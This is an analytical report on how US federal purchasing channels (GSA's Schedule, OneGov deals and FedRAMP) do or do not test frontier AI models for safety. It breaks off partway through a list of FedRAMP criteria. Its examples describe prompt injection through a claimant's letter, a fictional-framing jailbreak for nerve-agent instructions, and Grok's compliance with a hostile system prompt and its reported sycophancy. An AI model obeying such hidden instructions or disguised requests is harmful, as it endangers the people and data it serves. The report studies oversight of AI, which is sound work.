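# Safety testing of frontier AI models in streamlined US government purchasing

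## How an AI model reaches a federal employee

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. US federal agencies rarely build such models. They buy access to them, usually as a chatbot or a programming interface that runs on a vendor's cloud. They mostly use contracts whose prices and terms another agency has already negotiated. That agency is usually the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide contracts. GSA also houses the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which reviews the security of cloud services so that agencies can share the results.

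Streamlined purchasing saves time because each agency reuses work that others have done. How much an agency can rely on that work depends on what the earlier reviewer examined, especially whether anyone tested how the model itself behaves.

### Three things to test

If a benefits office uses a chatbot to summarise letters from claimants, it depends on the computer system that hosts the chatbot, the model that writes the summaries, and how well those summaries suit the job. Any one of these can fail while the other two are fine.

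A security assessment checks whether the computer system hosting a service protects data and resists intrusion. For example, if the vendor had misconfigured its storage so that another customer could read the office's chat logs, an assessor would find the fault by inspecting the access controls. Typing questions into the chatbot would not reveal it, because the answers would look normal.

A model-level evaluation tests the model itself, including its dangerous capabilities, resistance to misuse and reliability, regardless of how the buyer uses it. Suppose a model refuses a plain request for instructions to make a nerve agent, but supplies them when the user asks for a scene in a novel. An evaluator who tries disguised requests would find this. The security assessor would miss it because they check safeguards such as encryption and passwords, and a trial on claimants' letters would miss it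 because the letters don't involve chemistry.

A use-case evaluation tests whether an AI tool works acceptably for one government task. For example, the chatbot might write fluent summaries but regularly leave out the claimant's appeal deadline. People testing the model for general use could rate its summaries highly and miss this omission because they never had this office's letters, and the security assessor would miss it too.

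The boundaries between these tests are not always clear. If a claimant hides instructions in a letter and the chatbot obeys them by sending data elsewhere, both the model and the system around it are at fault, and either tester might notice. Still, passing one test is weak evidence about the other two, so an approval means little unless one knows what the approver examined.

### From the vendor's offer to the desk

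Six decisions lie between a vendor's offer and an employee's continued use of the product. The order can vary because an agency may finish its security review before or after it buys the product.

| Step | Who decides | The question to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contract listing | GSA contracting officer | Are the prices fair and reasonable, and the terms acceptable? |
| Agency order | Contracting officer at the buying agency | Which listed vendor offers the best value for this need? |
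| Security authorisation | Agency authorising official | Is the risk of running this system acceptable? |
| Approval of use | Programme office, with the chief AI officer for sensitive uses | Could this use significantly affect rights or safety, and are the safeguards in place? |
| Daily use | Programme manager and contracting officer | Does the tool still do what the agency bought it for? |
| Model update | The vendor, unless the contract gives the agency a say | Is the new version good enough to replace the old one? |

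The vendor first applies to join the Multiple Award Schedule (formerly the Federal Supply Schedule, a name the regulations still use), GSA's standing catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from which agencies order commercial products. Under GSA's *Part 538* (2026), the contracting officer negotiates a discount from the vendor's commercial price list. The officer compares the offer with what the vendor's best customers pay, or with prices on other government contracts, and considers factors such as volume, warranties and delivery. The evaluation instructions don't include trying out the product.

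In August 2025, GSA added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the Schedule. In GSA's announcement, Josh Gruenbaum, who heads its purchasing arm, said the agency was focused on models that "prioritize truthfulness, accuracy, transparency, and freedom from ideological bias". One could test models for these properties, but the announcement describes no such testing.

Agencies do not have to buy a listed product, and one that wants it places an order under the existing contract. How much comparison the agency's contracting officer must do depends on the order's value, according to GSA's *Ordering under the Federal Supply Schedule*. For the smallest purchases, the officer can choose any listed vendor that meets the need. For a mid-sized purchase of a clearly defined, fixed-price subscription, the officer can review three vendors' catalogue entries. Above that level, the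 officer normally posts a request for quotations or sends one to enough vendors to expect three replies. The officer does not have to decide again whether the listed price is reasonable or the vendor is a responsible contractor, because GSA decided both when it listed the product.

An agency that expects to order repeatedly can set up a blanket purchase agreement, which fixes terms in advance. OneGov, which GSA launched in April 2025, is a programme of government-wide discount deals that GSA negotiates directly with technology companies. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, described OneGov as a purchasing path for agencies that want to experiment "on low-risk use cases" (Nextgov/FCW, *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says*). The Defense Department can also use an "other transaction agreement", which is often for prototypes and is exempt from most ordinary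 procurement rules.

A general duty to test AI first appears at the order stage. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires agencies evaluating proposals to test the AI on offer "to the greatest extent practicable" to understand its capabilities and limitations. The duty covers contracts that follow from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and older contracts once an agency renews or extends them. GSA listed the three chatbots before that date, and OMB does not say how the duty applies to a new order under an older Schedule contract. OMB exempts national security systems, the intelligence agencies, and common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text.

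After buying a chatbot, an agency still needs an authority to operate before deploying it. This is an agency official's formal acceptance of the risk of running the system. OMB bases the requirement on federal information security law and applies it to any AI system that an agency operates or that a vendor operates for it. The official can take much of the evidence from a FedRAMP review but must still sign the authorisation, and the agency remains responsible for it. This authorisation, which covers the hosting system, is what most people mean when they call a product "authorised for government use".

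The agency decides separately whether staff may use the chatbot for a given job. OMB reserves its heavier safeguards for high-impact AI, which Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* describes as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. For such uses, agencies must test before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor performance and allow for human intervention, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements (Sacilotto and Lerman, 2025, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*). Agencies otherwise design much of this step themselves, which the think tank FAS expects will make practice less consistent.

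This scheme does not suit general-purpose chatbots well. An agency that buys one for drafting emails will probably classify the use as low-impact, but nothing in the software stops an employee from asking it whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit. OMB asks agencies to identify "reasonably foreseeable use cases" while they plan a purchase, and a chatbot that will attempt almost any task has many of them.

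Once staff are using the chatbot, the agency has to keep monitoring it. OMB requires contract terms that let the agency check performance and risk regularly, and suggests doing so quarterly or twice a year. In an independent evaluation, the agency must use data it has defined itself. The data should resemble what the tool will process in real work, and the vendor should not have access to it, which makes it harder to tune a product to the test. The agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but then it must monitor the testing closely and, if practicable, obtain results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce. The stated aim is to ensure that the system is "fit for purpose", so this is a use-case evaluation, and as written it is fairly well designed.

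Updates are the weakest point in the sequence. A vendor can replace a hosted model overnight without the agency installing anything, and the product may keep its name. OMB only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one falls short. It also asks them to consider requiring notice of new features. If an agency negotiates neither term, its test results may describe a model that its staff no longer use.

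### Why the fast routes exist

The preference for ready-made products goes back to the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 and is now codified in the U.S. Code under *Preference for commercial products and commercial services*. Agencies must, as far as practicable, describe their needs by function or performance, so that products already on sale can compete with items made to government order. Agencies may also ask vendors to prove that their product has "achieved commercial market acceptance".

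The government thus relies on the market for some of its checking. This is sensible for spreadsheet software, since thousands of paying customers will run into most of the faults that matter. It works less well for faults that ordinary customers never trigger. Even if a million people are satisfied with a model's help with emails, that is almost no evidence of how it would respond to someone who patiently seeks its help with a weapon.

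Agencies also use shared contracts to pool their demand. Part 8 of the *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the government's main purchasing rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), describes the Schedule as a simplified process with "prices associated with volume buying". Agencies must use an existing government-wide contract if the White House has designated it for required use, and should consider one in other cases. OneGov goes further by treating the whole government as a single customer.

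Relying on one review also avoids repeated work. If GSA has established that a vendor is solvent and its price is fair, a second agency gains little from checking again, and the vendor has to answer the same questions twice. FedRAMP applies the same reasoning to cloud security. The reasoning holds whenever the thing under review is the same for every buyer, so it covers the model about as well as the hosting system, provided agencies receive the same version. It does not extend to the task, because a benefits office and a weather service need different things from the same chatbot.

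### What counts as skipping a test

Fast purchasing can skip a safety test only if the ordinary route, a full competition for commercial software, includes that test. Any claim by critics that fast purchasing skips safety testing therefore has to be checked against the ordinary route first.

For a purchase above $9 million, an agency normally issues a request for proposals and chooses among the vendors' submissions. Under Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the agency usually needs to judge only technical merit (how well the product meets the stated requirement), price and past performance. For emerging technology, past performance should include the vendor's experience in the commercial market. For purchases up to $9 million, the agency can use simplified procedures, which allow it to accept quotations instead of formal offers and don't require it to score them.

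The ordinary route relies heavily on the vendor for testing. Under Part 46 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the government "must rely on contractors' existing quality assurance systems" instead of doing its own inspection and testing before the vendor hands over a commercial product, unless inspection during production is customary in that market. The rule predates the overhaul. The earlier wording, in *46.202-1 Contracts for commercial products and commercial services*, differs only in using "shall" instead of "must", and the 1994 law already called for regulations to this effect.

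The standard commercial clause, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Items* (2010), reserves the government's right to "inspect or test" whatever the vendor tenders. The November 2023 edition that SamSearch (2026) reproduces has the same words. An agency may choose not to use that right. Under Part 12, agencies also generally must not require software vendors to supply technical information that the vendors do not customarily give the public. For a frontier model, that could well include the developer's unpublished safety results.

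*12.402 Acceptance* (2026), part of the codified FAR, treats reliance on the vendor's assurances as generally suitable for noncomplex products. If a complex product or critical application requires alternative inspection procedures, the contracting officer must write them into the contract. The overhauled Part 12 has no equivalent passage.

Both texts exist at once because the overhaul began with class deviations. A class deviation is an agency's authorised departure from its codified purchasing rules, and an agency can use one before formal rulemaking. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, by Sacilotto, Howard and Sizemore, reports that the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, issued model deviations in 2025. The council plans 12 proposed rules to make the changes permanent. The first four, which the SBA Office of Advocacy summarised in June 2026, leave out Parts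 8, 12 and 46.

The overhauled Part 46 keeps some of the stricter treatment. It still requires "higher-level" quality standards for complex or critical items, and it defines complex items as those with qualities "not wholly visible in the end item". A frontier model fits that definition fairly well. But the standards it gives as examples, such as ISO 9001 and related aerospace standards, govern how a company manages its work. A developer could meet them and still sell a model that gives users dangerous information about nerve agents.

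OMB's requirement that agencies test proposals is also part of the baseline, because it is not limited to the fast routes. It is the closest thing in ordinary purchasing to a model-level evaluation. An agency could read "capabilities and limitations" broadly to include dangerous capabilities and resistance to misuse, but OMB does not list either as a required test.

Neither the 1994 law nor the FAR's rules on commercial products and quality, before or after the overhaul, make a model-level evaluation a condition of award. An agency running a full competition can choose to require one, and vendors would then have to meet that requirement or stay out. Strictly speaking, a fast route "skips" a test when a full competition for the same software would have obliged the agency to carry it out or obtain it.

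## Schedule contracts, blanket purchase agreements and OneGov deals

Government buyers spent more than $52.5 billion through the Multiple Award Schedule in fiscal year 2025, according to GSA. The schedule includes products as different as cutlery and cloud computing, and GSA puts frontier models through much the same steps as everything else on it.

### What GSA checks before listing a product

A vendor that wants a Schedule contract sends GSA its commercial price list, details of the discounts it gives other customers, financial statements and evidence of past work. A software vendor adds its licence terms. A reseller normally adds a letter from the manufacturer agreeing to supply the product. A vendor could attach safety test results for a model, but GSA does not normally ask for them.

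The contracting officer spends much of the review on price, and even the price data is not very reliable. *GSA OIG Flags FAS Product Data Gaps in Pricing System* (Jamison, 2026) reports that GSA's inspector general found discrepancies in manufacturer names and part numbers, and no effective process for keeping product data accurate.

The officer also decides whether the vendor is "responsible", meaning it has the money, track record and integrity to perform the contract. Google would pass this check even if its latest model were unsafe. If a reseller holds the contract, GSA has reviewed the reseller but may never have looked at the developer. According to Washington Technology's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (2026), GSA officials want manufacturers to become direct Schedule contractors. That would at least bring the developer into the review.

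Goods on the Schedule must also generally come from the United States or a country with a suitable trade agreement. For services, the rule depends on where the seller is established, so an American chatbot company meets it. GSA enforces its origin rules. *SBA, GSA Remove Falsely Advertised 'Made in America' Products From GSA Marketplace* (Bennet, 2026) reported that GSA and the Small Business Administration pulled 22 flatware products after a manufacturer complained about false labels.

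Finally, the officer negotiates terms. Commercial licences often contain promises that a federal agency cannot lawfully make, such as covering the vendor's legal losses without limit, and the officer has to make sure they don't bind the agency. GSA issued a dedicated contract clause for AI around the start of October 2026 (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*), when the big chatbots had already been in the catalogue for over a year.

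A company that already holds a Schedule contract can add a new item by asking GSA to modify the contract, without applying again. The company supplies price and origin details, and the contracting officer decides whether the price is fair and the item falls within the contract's scope. This shortcut is sensible for a furniture maker adding a desk, but with AI it is less clear what counts as a new item. In its August 2025 announcement, GSA listed Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, which are brand names that each cover many successive models. OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra when it renewed its discount deal in September 2026, according to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026). That model did not exist when GSA listed ChatGPT. If the catalogue entry is for a subscription, OpenAI probably needed no modification to offer a new model through it.

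GSA also cut about 1,600 contracts in the 2025 financial year, for an estimated saving of more than $24 million a year. The reasons it gave were low sales, non-compliance by contractors, duplication and weak demand (GSA, 2026). None of these would apply to a popular model that gives dangerous answers, unless its vendor had also broken a term of the contract.

### What GSA said it had evaluated in August 2025

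GSA claimed to have considered more than price when it listed the three chatbots. Davis (2025), in *US adds OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic to list of approved AI vendors*, cited a Bloomberg report in which GSA said it had assessed the companies on security and performance. Catenaa (2025), in *US Adds OpenAI, Google and Anthropic To List Of Approved AI Vendors*, relied on the same report but wrote that GSA had evaluated the models. The difference matters because an official can assess a company's security by reading its certificates but has to run a model to evaluate it. GSA's own announcement does not make clear whether it ran the models, and neither press account names a test or a score.

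GSA had people testing models at the time. In an interview that month for FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*, Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said the agency had developed a method of red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and had set up an AI safety team. He said GSA approved "model families" once they passed its evaluation sets, but he did not say that a model had to pass before GSA would list it on the Schedule. These testers may have supplied the assessment that GSA mentioned to Bloomberg.

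"Security" is not much clearer. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking their own FedRAMP accreditation around the time of the listing, and meanwhile reached agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. So GSA apparently didn't require a developer to finish its own FedRAMP review before the listing.

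Smith (2026), in *GSA Is Reworking How New Tech Reaches Federal Agencies*, reported that GSA now generally pilots new technology first and then passes what it learns to standards bodies, reversing the order that agencies had followed for years. This approach has some merit for AI, since a standard written before anyone has used the product might cover the wrong faults. However, the first agencies to buy a product are then using it while it is still being tested.

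### How an agency sets up an agreement or places an order

GSA rewrote the ordering procedures as part of the wider purchasing overhaul, and every agency that orders from the Schedule has had to follow the new version since 3 November 2025. Koses (2025), GSA's senior procurement executive, called the old framework "overly prescriptive" in *General Service Administration Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviation, Federal Supply Schedule*. Koses told contracting staff who needed clarification to "Try asking GSAi first", the agency's in-house chatbot.

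His summary of what GSA kept and removed mentions no product test. Among the removed rules was one requiring the head of an agency to approve any single-vendor blanket purchase agreement worth more than $100 million. GSA dropped it because no statute required it. The approval was meant to restrain single-vendor deals rather than to examine the product, but it could have prompted an agency head to ask how anyone knew an AI company's model was safe.

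To set up a blanket purchase agreement, an agency chooses one or more Schedule vendors using the same steps as for an order of that size. It then documents what it needs, how long the agreement lasts, who may place orders, and any terms the Schedule contract lacks. If several vendors hold the agreement, the agency must normally invite all of them to compete for larger orders.

An official has to review the agreement in writing at least once a year, or before extending it. The official considers whether it still represents the best value, whether purchases have exceeded the estimate, whether staff are following the ordering procedures, whether the vendor might give a bigger discount, and whether the underlying contract is still in force. A diligent official could decide that a model that has got worse is no longer good value, but GSA does not tell anyone to check whether the model has changed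 since the last review.

The two thresholds that separate small, mid-sized and large orders rose to $15,000 and $350,000 in October 2025.

| Value of the order | What the officer must do | Where a model test could come in |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $15,000 | Pick any Schedule vendor that can meet the need | Only in a trial that the agency arranges itself |
| $15,000 to $350,000, for a clearly defined product at a fixed price | Look at three vendors' catalogue entries, or ask for quotations | In a request for quotations, if the officer chooses to issue one |
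| $15,000 to $350,000, for anything else | Post a request for quotations or send it to three vendors | In the request |
| Above $350,000 | Post a request, or send it to enough vendors to expect three replies, and state how the agency will choose | In the stated basis for choosing |

The officer has a lot of freedom within these bands. Agencies don't have to have an evaluation plan or score quotations. An officer can place some of the smaller orders orally and can pay for an order of any size with a government purchase card, subject to the agency's limits. The officer must check that the government has not barred the vendor, and must record enough information to support the choice.

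This freedom also lets an agency demand safety evidence. It could state in its request that it will prefer vendors who supply recent test results on resistance to misuse, or that it will try each model on its own documents before choosing. Before ordering, it may ask for further concessions, such as notice before the vendor changes models. OMB's instruction to test AI while evaluating proposals also favors gathering such evidence. But an officer who can order after reading three catalogue pages has no proposals to evaluate, so the instruction seems to add little in that case.

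One ordering rule does give agencies a practical reason to compare models. An officer may not buy an item "peculiar to one manufacturer" unless the brand is essential to the need and market research shows that competing products would not meet it. Claude is peculiar to Anthropic, so an agency that specifies Claude has to explain why Gemini would not meet its need. Above $350,000, an agency that wants to skip competition altogether needs a statutory reason, such as urgency or uniqueness, and normally has to publish its justification within 14 days. A side-by-side trial on the agency's own work would be about the best evidence it could offer, but that would be a use-case evaluation, and the agency would learn little from it about dangerous capabilities.

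OpenAI's renewed deal lets agencies order directly from the company, through resellers, or through cloud marketplaces. An agency that buys from a reseller contracts with a firm that didn't train the model and may not have any test results. If the agency wants access to results or a warning about updates, the reseller has to get a matching promise from the developer.

Officials still have good reasons to like the short route. In GovCIO's *AI Forces Agencies to Rethink Federal Procurement*, a Transportation Department adviser named Chaudhry said that with a government-wide contract in place, "all I have to worry about is a task order". He added that market research on AI goes out of date within six months, before an agency can finish writing a contract. Test results go out of date too. If an agency spends a year on a thorough competition, the vendor might withdraw the tested model before the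 competition ends.

### What the OneGov deals offer

OneGov deals use these same channels and mainly change the price. A price of a dollar or less removes one reason for officials to delay buying AI tools. Whitman told Nextgov/FCW that GSA did not want the tools to "appear so distinct to normal federal procurement eyes" that officials would leave them for later.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their government products for $1 per agency for a year. Google charged $0.47 per agency for Gemini for Government. xAI charged $0.42 per organisation for its Grok models under an 18-month deal, which GSA described as its longest AI agreement so far.

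The OneGov programme grew quickly. GSA's *OneGov Saves Taxpayers $1.1 Billion in First Year* reported 20 agreements with major vendors. The claimed savings had reached about $1.68 billion by September 2026. GSA attributed roughly $1.4 billion of that to AI agreements, which it said had expanded access to AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees.

The reported savings of $1.4 billion come to $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees with access, which looks more like a discount from list prices than money that agencies would otherwise have spent. GSA did not explain its method in the announcement. However, a GSA official, Birgit Smeltzer, said the total might be too low because some agencies had used OneGov prices as leverage in their own negotiations. Some employees with access may also never open the tool.

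The first AI deals began to expire in the autumn of 2026. From 1 October, OpenAI replaced its $1 offer with a 50% discount on usage, which it measures in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The new deal has no minimum order and lasts until the end of 2028. Anthropic extended its offer by a month, to 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). Google extended its offer twice, most recently to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

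Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said GSA had launched the AI deals because agencies wanted to try new technologies "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". By that account, the cheap year was a kind of test that would show whether staff found the tools useful. It would probably not show how a model responds to a determined attacker, unless one targeted it during that year.

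### Whether tiny prices avoid scrutiny

Besides saving money, these prices can let a company avoid competition. Under the ordering rules, an officer can place an order below $15,000 with any vendor without comparing it with another, and a $1 order is far below that limit. This is true even if the Claude offer is $1 per user, as Will's September report describes it, since an agency with 10,000 users would still pay only $10,000.

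The agency does, however, avoid having to compare vendors. If Grok had cost an agency $1 million, the officer would have had to seek quotations, state a basis for choosing, and consider every reply fairly, but nobody would have had to test whether Grok helps people make weapons. A higher price would have given the agency a chance to ask for such a test. That chance has some value, but losing it is much less serious than losing a safeguard. An agency needs an authority to operate for a chatbot whatever its price, even if it costs 42 cents.

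The objection is stronger for later purchases, because Smeltzer expects OneGov prices to rise eventually and OpenAI's usage charges already let an agency's bill grow with use. A department that spent $400,000 a year would cross the upper threshold and have to hold a proper competition. By then its staff would know one product, and its officials might find it easy to argue that no other would meet their needs. GSA's procedures also allow an agency to skip competition for a "logical follow-on" to an order that it placed competitively. Since GSA treats all Schedule ordering as competitive, an agency might claim that its original $1 order qualifies, although a reviewer could reasonably reject that claim.

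GSA officials have worried about this too, and told MeriTalk in 2025 that they were already working on how to stop short-term discounts from creeping into agencies' infrastructure. They pushed for longer deals as part of the answer. At least one discount has led to a large contract. The Transportation Department chose Google Workspace, an office suite, under a five-year, $89 million contract, and executives at Google and the reseller Carahsoft told FedScoop that OneGov savings had made it possible. The executives had a commercial interest in saying so, and an office suite isn't a frontier model, but the contract is a reason not to assume that these orders will stay small.

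### The Grok listing

Grok is the only model that outsiders can follow from a public failure, through a government test, to a listing and a dispute over whether to keep it.

In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler posts on the social network X. Someone had apparently added a line to its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user's question) telling it not to "shy away" from certain claims. Within days, the Defense Department gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. In a Senate speech on 15 July, published in the Congressional Record as *Department of Defense and Grok AI* (2025), a senator called the contract "dangerous" and demanded to know how it had happened. When news emerged that GSA was also interested in Grok, House Democrats asked the agency in a letter about cybersecurity rules and the benefit to Musk's businesses.

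GSA left Grok out of the August listing. It had planned a deal like those of xAI's competitors, but the plan fell through after the posts, according to a Wired report summarised in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. Instead, Whitman's team tested the model with no system prompt, then with an ordinary one, and then with a hostile one. This design suited the fault well, because a single added line seems to have caused it, and a tester who used only the default settings could easily have missed it.

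In September 2025 GSA announced the 42-cent deal. An unnamed GSA official told FedScoop that the safety team had examined Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the reported behaviour, tested for systemic bias, and looked for the root cause. The office of the chief data officer then decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines.

So GSA did test the model's own behaviour before the deal, which the Schedule rules did not require. The value of the test is hard to judge because GSA published no results with the deal, and the official described testing for hate speech and bias but did not mention weapons or cyberattacks. The deal also included Grok 4 Fast, a newer model that the official did not list among those tested. Perhaps GSA treated it as part of an approved family. If so, GSA assumed that related models behave alike, even though a one-line change to a prompt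 had just made a single model behave very differently.

GSA also offered Grok to other agencies before using it itself. After the deal, it kept the model off its own AI platform because internal safety testing was still going on, according to Briefly's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok*. This is defensible, since a listing only allows other agencies to buy the model and leaves each to decide whether to use it. But an agency reading the catalogue could not have known that GSA was not yet using the model.

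Advocacy groups asked the White House budget office to intervene. More than 30 organisations had already signed a letter arguing that Grok conflicted with the administration's own policy against ideological bias in AI. *The US Government’s Use of Elon Musk’s Grok AI Undermines Its Own* (Branch, 2025) describes a further appeal in October, in which Public Citizen, a consumer group, and its allies asked for Grok to be suspended. Around the turn of the year, people used Grok to generate sexual images of real people. In a letter to the defense secretary, Warren (2026) cited an estimate of more than three million sexual images, over 23,000 of them showing children. Public Citizen and its allies sent a third letter in February.

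By this point critics were making legal arguments as well as moral ones. A contributor to the Yale Journal on Regulation argued that an agency cannot defend continuing to rely on a system whose behaviour now differs materially from what the agency assumed at purchase. A similar article in Lawfare argued that federal guidance obliges agencies to reassess AI that poses a serious risk instead of trusting an earlier approval. Both arguments are persuasive about agencies that use Grok. They apply less easily to the catalogue listing, because OMB makes the agency using a tool responsible for monitoring it, and the ordering procedures do not assign anyone to reassess listed models.

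The most serious evidence came from a GSA team studying AI, which sent top officials a report on Grok's safety problems, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). The team wrote that the failures were not confined to unusual cases and "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that the model too readily does what it is told when nobody has added extra filters. According to Futurism's summary of the Journal's reporting, the concerns reached Ed Forst, the head of GSA, and the agency considered Grok sycophantic and easy to manipulate.

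Much of this account comes from anonymous sources, but GSA did not dispute in its reply that the report existed. Josh Gruenbaum, then head of GSA's purchasing arm, said that the agency rigorously evaluates frontier models through an internal review. He said GSA had followed its procedures in this case and would "maintain our determination to keep it on schedule", presumably meaning the Multiple Award Schedule. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Journal. In January, Musk had announced that xAI would restrict Grok's image tools to paying customers, which addressed the complaint about images but not the wider one about compliance.

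It is unclear why GSA's testers seem to have cleared Grok in September and condemned it a few months later. They may have tested a different version, used harder prompts, or removed safeguards that an agency would normally leave on. Any of these would matter to a buyer. In March 2026 Senator Warren wrote to the Defense Department to request information that an ordering agency might have expected to find listed with the price. She asked the department to summarise GSA's concerns, explain what it had done about each, and say whether it had tested Grok itself.

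The listing did not change in response to the report, and the published term of the 42-cent offer runs to March 2027. The case does not show that GSA cannot act against a vendor. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in early 2026, during a dispute over military use of Claude, GSA publicly backed him, and Forst spoke of working with AI companies "who fit the bill". But that dispute was about Anthropic's terms of sale, and the flatware makers lost their place because of a label. With Grok, GSA had an adverse safety report from its own staff but no published rule for what should follow from one.

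## What FedRAMP examines in an AI service

The agency official who signs a chatbot's authority to operate relies heavily on FedRAMP's review of the vendor's cloud service. FedRAMP's reviewers examine the model and the servers around it only to find out whether government data is safe there, and they don't test how the model answers people.

### How a review works

FedRAMP dates from 2011. Assessors check a cloud service against a common set of security requirements, and officials at each agency use the results to decide whether to accept the risk, according to OMB's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program*.

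The provider first decides what the assessor will examine. Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), it must include everything likely to handle federal customer data or to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that data. For the benefits office's chatbot, the scope would include the servers, the stored conversations and the model, because the model processes claimants' letters. It would exclude ordinary software that the office installs on its own computers.

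The model is inside the boundary, but the assessor is interested only in what it could do to the data. If hidden instructions in a claimant's letter made the chatbot send files to a stranger, the data would no longer be confidential, and an assessor should care. If the chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent, no federal data would be at risk. The case is less clear if the chatbot summarizes a letter and omits an appeal deadline. One could call that a failure of integrity, but security specialists mostly use that word for protection against improper changes to information, and the original letter would be intact.

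Some AI services run on other companies' models. The chief executive of Perplexity, an AI search company, says it offers federal employees answers "across every major AI model". FedRAMP requires providers to document how they use each outside resource in scope, why they need it, and how they limit its possible effect on federal data. Providers do not have to report how an outside model performed in safety tests.

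The provider then gathers evidence about the security of its service. On FedRAMP's older route, Rev5, the provider describes how it meets each item in a government catalogue of security controls, such as limits on who can administer the system. The faster route, FedRAMP 20x, relies on Key Security Indicators, which are security outcomes the provider demonstrates largely through automated checks. For example, a provider could run a daily script to check that every administrator account requires two-factor login, instead of writing a paragraph promising that it does. The script is better evidence of security because it can catch an account that somebody forgot.

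An assessor, normally an independent company, checks what the provider has submitted. FedRAMP (2025) announced that it would do this itself for the first three AI services on its priority list, which it had never done before. That probably saved time, but an outside assessor would have been more convincing because FedRAMP had also promised to encourage agencies to adopt these services. However, FedRAMP (2026) reported that outside assessors in a later pilot were unsure how deep and broad their testing needed to be.

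FedRAMP then decides whether to certify the service. Providers used to need an agency to sponsor them, and sponsors were hard to find. OpenAI had approached the US Agency for International Development about helping before the administration shut most of that agency, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*. On the 20x route, FedRAMP certifies services directly, without a sponsor, according to the assessment firm Schellman. A sponsor's role was to review security, but it would at least have been a customer with real work for the product to do.

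FedRAMP certification does not replace an agency's own authority to operate. In May 2026 FedRAMP replaced the term "FedRAMP authorization" with "FedRAMP Certification" because, according to its *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people inside and outside government had taken the old term to mean "a blanket risk acceptance" for every agency. Even after an agency authorizes a service, the draft rules in FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) require the agency to email FedRAMP if the provider's reports raise concerns that might lead the agency to stop using the service.

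### What 20x changes and what the classes mean

GSA announced 20x in March 2025. Stephen Ehikian, then GSA's deputy administrator, said it cut the process from months to a few weeks. FedRAMP ran 20x as a pilot until June 2026, when it published its Consolidated Rules and opened 20x for general use, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027, so an AI company that applies later will have to use 20x.

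FedRAMP also replaced its three impact levels with four classes. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) shows roughly how the levels and classes correspond and how many services FedRAMP had certified through 20x by early November 2026. Providers earned the pilot certifications before the Consolidated Rules came out.

| Class | Closest old level | 20x certifications |
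|---|---|---|
| A | None (a new entry level) | Seven |
| B | Low | 12 pilot certifications, including Google's Gemini for Government |
| C | Moderate | One full certification (Perplexity) and about 14 pilot ones, including ChatGPT |
| D | High | None |

Class C roughly corresponds to the old moderate impact level, which covered services holding controlled unclassified information (sensitive material that is not secret). But an impact level describes how much harm a security failure would do, and federal standards require each agency to set one for its own systems. A class mostly reflects how much documentation and continuing reporting the provider supplies. A benefits office with a moderate-level system would probably look for a Class C service, then have to decide whether the provider's evidence was good enough.

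Neither scheme ranks a service by how capable or dangerous its model is, so a payroll tool and a chatbot that can write working cyberattacks could both be Class C.

The other large change is that providers have to keep showing that their services are secure. FedRAMP's leaders said in Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP 20x Is Recasting Compliance as Continuous Trust* that they wanted to replace occasional assessments with persistent assurance. Providers must now report every quarter on incidents, vulnerabilities they have decided to accept, major changes, and which agencies use the service directly, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedRAMP also expects them to deal within two to four days with serious flaws that attackers could reach over the internet. For an agency worried about stolen chat logs, this is a clear improvement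 on a long document updated once a year.

### The criteria for giving AI services priority

On 12 August 2025 the Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together the heads of technology at federal agencies, asked FedRAMP to give chatbots priority. FedRAMP (2025) published its criteria six days later. They apply to conversational AI meant for "routine and repeated use by federal workers", and a service has to meet all five:

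- It offers enterprise features: single sign-on, automatic creation and removal of user accounts, permissions that depend on a person's role, and real-time analytics.
- It keeps customer data separate and protected. If a model trains on an agency's data, what it learns cannot leave the agency's environment without permission.
- At least five of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act want it, or the council has specifically recommended it.
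- Agencies can buy it through the Multiple Award Schedule.
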